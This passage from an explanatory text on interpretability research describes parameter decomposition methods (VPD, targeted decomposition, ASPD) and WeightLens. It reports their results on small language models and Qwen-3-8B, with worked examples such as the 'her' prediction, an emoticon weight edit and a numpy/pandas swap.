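These results count against the pruning method, not sparse training. The replication also replaced removed activations with zero, whereas OpenAI used averages. Zeros gave smaller circuits, but the researcher later suspected that averages might have given more faithful ones. The bracket circuit has better support than most because it correctly predicted the unpruned model's mistakes. Without such a check, a small circuit that performs a task well is weak evidence about how the unpruned model performs it.

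### Splitting an existing model's weights

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, build a stricter check into the search itself. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), rewrites each of a trained model's matrices as a sum:

W = u₁·v₁ᵀ + u₂·v₂ᵀ + u₃·v₃ᵀ + … + Δ

Each part has a direction v that it reads and a direction u that it writes. For an input x, it calculates v·x and adds that amount of u to the output. Each part has rank one, like a ROME edit. The remainder, Δ, is what the parts leave out. A matrix can have more parts than it has rows or columns, so the method can separate computations on features in superposition.

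The same matrix can be split into a sum of parts in many ways. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) returns every input unchanged. It is the sum of one part that reads and writes along (1, 0) and another that reads and writes along (0, 1). It is also the sum of a part that reads and writes along (0.6, 0.8) and one that reads and writes along (−0.8, 0.6). If the model only receives (1, 0) or (0, 1), the first split uses only one part on each input, while the second uses both.

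VPD chooses among such versions by four requirements:

- The parts must add up to the original weights.
- As few parts as possible should matter for any input.
- Removing any combination of the other parts, completely or partially, should leave the output unchanged.
- Each part should be as simple as possible.

The third requirement rules out adding special parts that only make an explanation look simpler. Suppose someone adds a part to the first version that reads and writes (0.6, 0.8), and puts its negative in the remainder so that the total stays the same. For the input (0.6, 0.8), this part alone gives the right output, so the explanation seems to need only one part. But switching the two ordinary parts back on without the remainder doubles the output to (1.2, 1.6). In the extreme case, someone could add a separate part for every text in the training data, which would explain nothing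 about the model.

### Five losses

To apply these requirements, VPD trains a second network that gives each part an importance, g, between 0 and 1 at every token. The method then runs the model with each part at some strength between g and 1. A part with an importance of 1 must stay fully on, while a part with an importance of 0 can have any strength. Training minimises a weighted sum of five quantities:

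1. the change in the model's output when a search picks the most damaging strengths
2. the change in its output when the strengths are random
3. the total importance of the parts, which is lower when fewer of them matter
4. a penalty for parts that matter often
5. the size of the remainder

The fourth quantity helps to separate unrelated jobs. If a part is fully important at n tokens, its penalty is proportional to n·log₂(1 + n). One part that does two jobs, each at three tokens, scores 6·log₂7 ≈ 16.8. Two parts that do one job each score a total of 2 × 3·log₂4 = 12, so splitting the jobs lowers the penalty. Even so, some of the parts that Bushnaq and colleagues found still seemed to do two unrelated things.

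### Ten thousand parts

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights. They decomposed all 24 of its attention and MLP matrices, leaving out the embedding and unembedding. The method could use up to 38,912 parts but used only 9,972. On average, 205 of those mattered at each token.

How well the parts reproduce the model's predictions depends on which parts are switched on. The last column of this table shows how much of its original training the model had completed when its loss was the same as the loss with those parts.

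| Version of the model | Loss | Equivalent share of training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100 |
| All parts, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82.4 |
| Unimportant parts at random strengths | 2.84 | 26.9 |
| Only parts with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8 |
| Only parts with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0 |

The increase from 2.71 to 2.94 undoes most of what the model gained from the last 88 per cent of its training, so an explanation based only on the important parts leaves out much of what the model learned.

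The decomposition also fails when the search for damaging strengths runs long enough. The researchers measured the damage with KL divergence, which is 0 if two sets of predictions are identical. If one model is certain of the next token and another gives it a probability of 50 per cent, the divergence is 0.69.

| Steps of adversarial search | KL divergence from the original |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
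| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

If the first model were certain of a prediction, a divergence of 25 would mean that the second model gave that prediction a probability of less than one in ten billion. This does not prove that the parts are wrong, because a strong enough adversary can also break a correct explanation. The researchers don't know how well a decomposition must resist an adversary before explanations of single texts can be safely combined into an explanation of the whole model.

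Other results are more encouraging. In one test, researchers gave a language model several texts on which a part mattered and one on which it didn't, and asked it to pick the odd one out. After they filtered out very low importances, VPD's parts did about as well as transcoder features. VPD also avoided feature splitting. When the researchers gave it up to eight times as much capacity, the number of parts in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, while larger transcoders kept adding features.

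VPD can also describe computations that several attention heads share. One part of a query matrix and one part of a key matrix make several heads in the same layer attend to recent tokens. Removing the query part greatly reduced that attention, while removing other query parts had little effect. Another pair of parts detects phrases such as "it is", but it often links the verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. Researchers could trace this small flaw to particular components of the weights, but they didn't test whether it leads to bad predictions.

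### The princess and her crown

Given "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with a probability of 58.6 per cent. To find out why, Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the parts of the model that this prediction needs. They first used an ordinary pruning method, which switches off all the other parts.

Six parts seemed to be enough to predict "her". Four detect that "princess" is female and carry this information to the next token through an attention layer. The other two respond to the verb "lost" and make a pronoun more likely. With these six parts alone, the probability of "her" rises to 89.5 per cent, well above its probability in the complete model. The same six also predict "her" when the sentence is about a lady.

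The researchers then left the six parts on and searched for strengths for all the other parts that would lower the probability of "her". It fell below 0.05 per cent. When they repeated the pruning with this adversarial search included, 150 parts remained. Even those did not fully explain the prediction, because an adversarial search still reduced the probability to 44.3 per cent.

The six parts do affect the complete model. Removing the last part in the path for "female" changes the model's top prediction to "his". But the six parts can't be the whole explanation, because they don't suppress the other computations that favour different words. The researchers traced the two main paths through the 150 parts and did not try to understand the rest.

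Another example from the same study shows a similar problem without an adversary, which suggests that the adversary is not simply too harsh. After "< u , v", the model predicts ">" with a probability of 54.7 per cent. When the researchers ran only the parts in their graph for this prediction, they could remove the ones that write the second attention layer's output and still get ">" almost every time. When they removed those same parts from the complete model, the probability fell to 1.5 per cent, so switching off the rest of the model had hidden the importance of that layer's output.

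A graph of 150 parts still shows only how strongly the parts influence one another on one text. Nobody can calculate the model's output from the graph alone, so Bushnaq and colleagues don't claim to have recovered the model's algorithm.

### The emoticon edit

Since a part belongs to the model's own weights, researchers can edit it directly. In the emoticon prank described earlier, Bushnaq and colleagues found six parts of one MLP matrix that respond to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", but not to colons elsewhere. They chose one of these and replaced the direction it writes with the unembedding direction for "o":

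new W = W − u·vᵀ − α·o·vᵀ

The first subtraction removes the old part. The second puts in the new part, where o is the unembedding direction scaled to length 1 and α sets the strength of the edit. The second term is subtracted because v·x is negative when this part detects an emoticon. If v·x is −4 and α is 3, the new part adds 12 times o to the residual stream.

The model then completed emoticons as shocked faces, as predicted. The researchers measured side effects by how much its other predictions changed, both within 20 tokens of an emoticon and across the whole dataset. They compared the edit with LoRA fine-tuning on the same matrix. With 10 training examples, fine-tuning caused fewer side effects than the edit near emoticons but more across the whole dataset. With 947 examples, it did better on both measures.

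The hand edit therefore has no clear practical advantage when a developer can collect enough examples. It might be useful when examples are scarce, or when someone needs to know exactly what an edit does. The researchers also admit that the case they picked was unusually easy, because the model had a few parts devoted almost entirely to emoticons.

### Decomposing only what matters

Decomposing an entire model takes a lot of computation, much of it for behaviour that nobody is investigating. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) look only for the parts that handle chosen inputs, and put the rest of each matrix into a single catch-all component.

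The method trains on two streams of text. On the target text, an adversary can weaken the catch-all, so the separate parts have to explain that text without relying on it. On ordinary text, the catch-all stays fully on, and training discourages interference from the separate parts. Without this second stream, removing parts that explain the target text perfectly can still disrupt the model on other text.

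Vigouroux and Sharkey first tried the method on a toy model with 100 known mechanisms. When they targeted three of these, the method found exactly those three. They then used the four-layer model that VPD had decomposed and targeted two lines of Python, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which programmers almost always complete with "np" and "pd". Two runs from different random starting points found largely the same parts. When a run targeted both lines together, 69 of the 77 parts it found were close matches for parts found by targeting one line at a time.

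A broader target was CSS, a language that controls the appearance of web pages. The method found 1,638 parts using about 7 per cent of the full decomposition's computation. When the researchers ran the model with only these parts, its predictions for CSS stayed fairly close to the original's (a KL divergence of about 0.6). On other languages the divergence was at least 2, and the model tended to repeat one common word, such as "the" in English. Some parts were surprisingly specific. One mattered for indentation in CSS but not in Python, and removing it worsened predictions for CSS but left those for other languages unchanged.

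The most impressive test used a 12-layer model about the size of GPT-2 small. The method found 248 parts for the two Python lines. When the researchers removed the parts specific to one line, the model lost the ability to complete that line with "np" or "pd", with almost no effect on other text. When they swapped the write directions of two pairs of parts, the model completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", including inside longer programs. Its other predictions barely changed, even where it had predicted "np" or "pd" for unrelated reasons.

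The researchers did not train the decomposition to allow such swaps, and they tried only these two pairs. Their result is therefore better evidence that the parts correspond to something real in the model than a good reconstruction would be. But short, memorised phrases are easy to edit, and Vigouroux and Sharkey expect general knowledge to be harder. They also warn that their method may miss backup mechanisms, because it can reproduce a behaviour using only some of the parts responsible and leave the rest in the catch-all.

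### One matrix of an 8-billion-weight model

*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) studies the largest model so far, Qwen-3-8B, but decomposes only one of its matrices, the one that writes the output of the attention heads in layer 17. Its method, ASPD, differs from VPD in two main ways. ASPD links each part to a feature of the activations, much like a sparse autoencoder feature, and switches the part on only when that feature is active. It also trains the parts to reproduce the matrix's own output, so it doesn't have to trace their effects through all the later layers.

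The researchers repeated the odd-one-out test on one matrix from each of three models. Guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time.

| Model | ASPD (%) | VPD (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 68 | 37 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 62 | 20 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 57 | 22 |

The comparison suggests that VPD does not yet work on larger models, but it comes from the developers of a rival method. A transcoder variant also scored 60 per cent on Qwen, so ASPD outperformed VPD there, but not every existing method.

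To test editing, Cao and colleagues removed the parts with the largest estimated effect on a chosen feature and measured how much that feature changed compared with all the others. On Qwen, ASPD's edits were 6.7 times as precise as removing randomly chosen parts, while VPD's were no better than random. But even ASPD's edits changed the chosen feature only about 5 per cent as much as they changed the other features.

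ASPD also drops two of VPD's requirements: that the parts add up to the original weights, and that the output survives the removal of any combination of unimportant parts. The researchers found that adding these requirements often made their results worse. However, the second requirement revealed that the six-part explanation of "her" was incomplete. ASPD's parts may be easier to label but explain less completely what the matrix does.

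In a separate experiment, Cao and colleagues decomposed all 72 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small into 442,368 parts, then looked for the known circuit that completes sentences like the one about John and Mary. They found parts that recognise a repeated name and parts that pass that information to later heads. When they removed one pair of query and key parts from the weights, the matching attention pattern largely disappeared. Knowing the circuit in advance made these parts easier to recognise, and several similar parts remained only partly understood.

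### Labelling features from their weights

A more modest approach is to use weights to label the features of a transcoder. *WeightLens*, a method from *Circuit Insights*, works through a model's features from the earliest layer to the last:

1. It multiplies the feature's weights by the embedding matrix and picks out tokens with exceptionally strong connections to it.
2. It finds earlier features with exceptionally strong connections and adds the tokens that describe them.
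3. It runs the model on the candidate tokens and keeps only those that activate the feature.

The third step removes tokens whose strong connections are only interference weights. WeightLens therefore uses more than the weights, but it doesn't need a large collection of texts or a language model to write the labels.

WeightLens found validated labels for 58.8 per cent of the features in GPT-2 small, 32.7 per cent in Gemma 2 2B and 25.4 per cent in Llama 3.2 1B. Another language model judged the labels for Gemma about as clear as those from methods that examine activations, or clearer. But the features often also responded to things the labels didn't cover. The method fails on features that depend on context, which are especially common in the middle layers of Gemma and Llama. It also reads a transcoder's weights, so it can label the units of an attribution graph but doesn't explain the original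 MLP's weights.

### How much debugging these methods allow

The bracket-counting circuit comes closest to showing how someone could find the cause of a fault by studying weights. The researchers could explain why its averaging would fail on long lists, and the complete model failed as they expected. They then looked for the same fault in a dense model, and a developer could do the same. But the sparse model can't replace the dense one, and the bridges have so far transferred changes in activations rather than repairs to weights. For now, sparse training is therefore more useful for learning what kinds of mistake to look for than for removing them.

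Parameter decomposition is better suited to repair because its parts belong to the model that needs repairing. The Python experiments, like the emoticon edit, covered all four tasks of debugging. But in both cases the researchers chose behaviours that looked easy to isolate, and they changed correct behaviour rather than fixing a fault.

Targeted decomposition doesn't need a theory about the cause of a fault, but the developer has to know which inputs to target. A developer with a real fault may have only a few bad outputs and no idea which inputs to choose. The number of parts is also a problem. If one pronoun in a four-layer model involves 150 parts, a dangerous piece of advice from a large model could involve far more, and the few that are easiest to understand may not be the ones that need to change.
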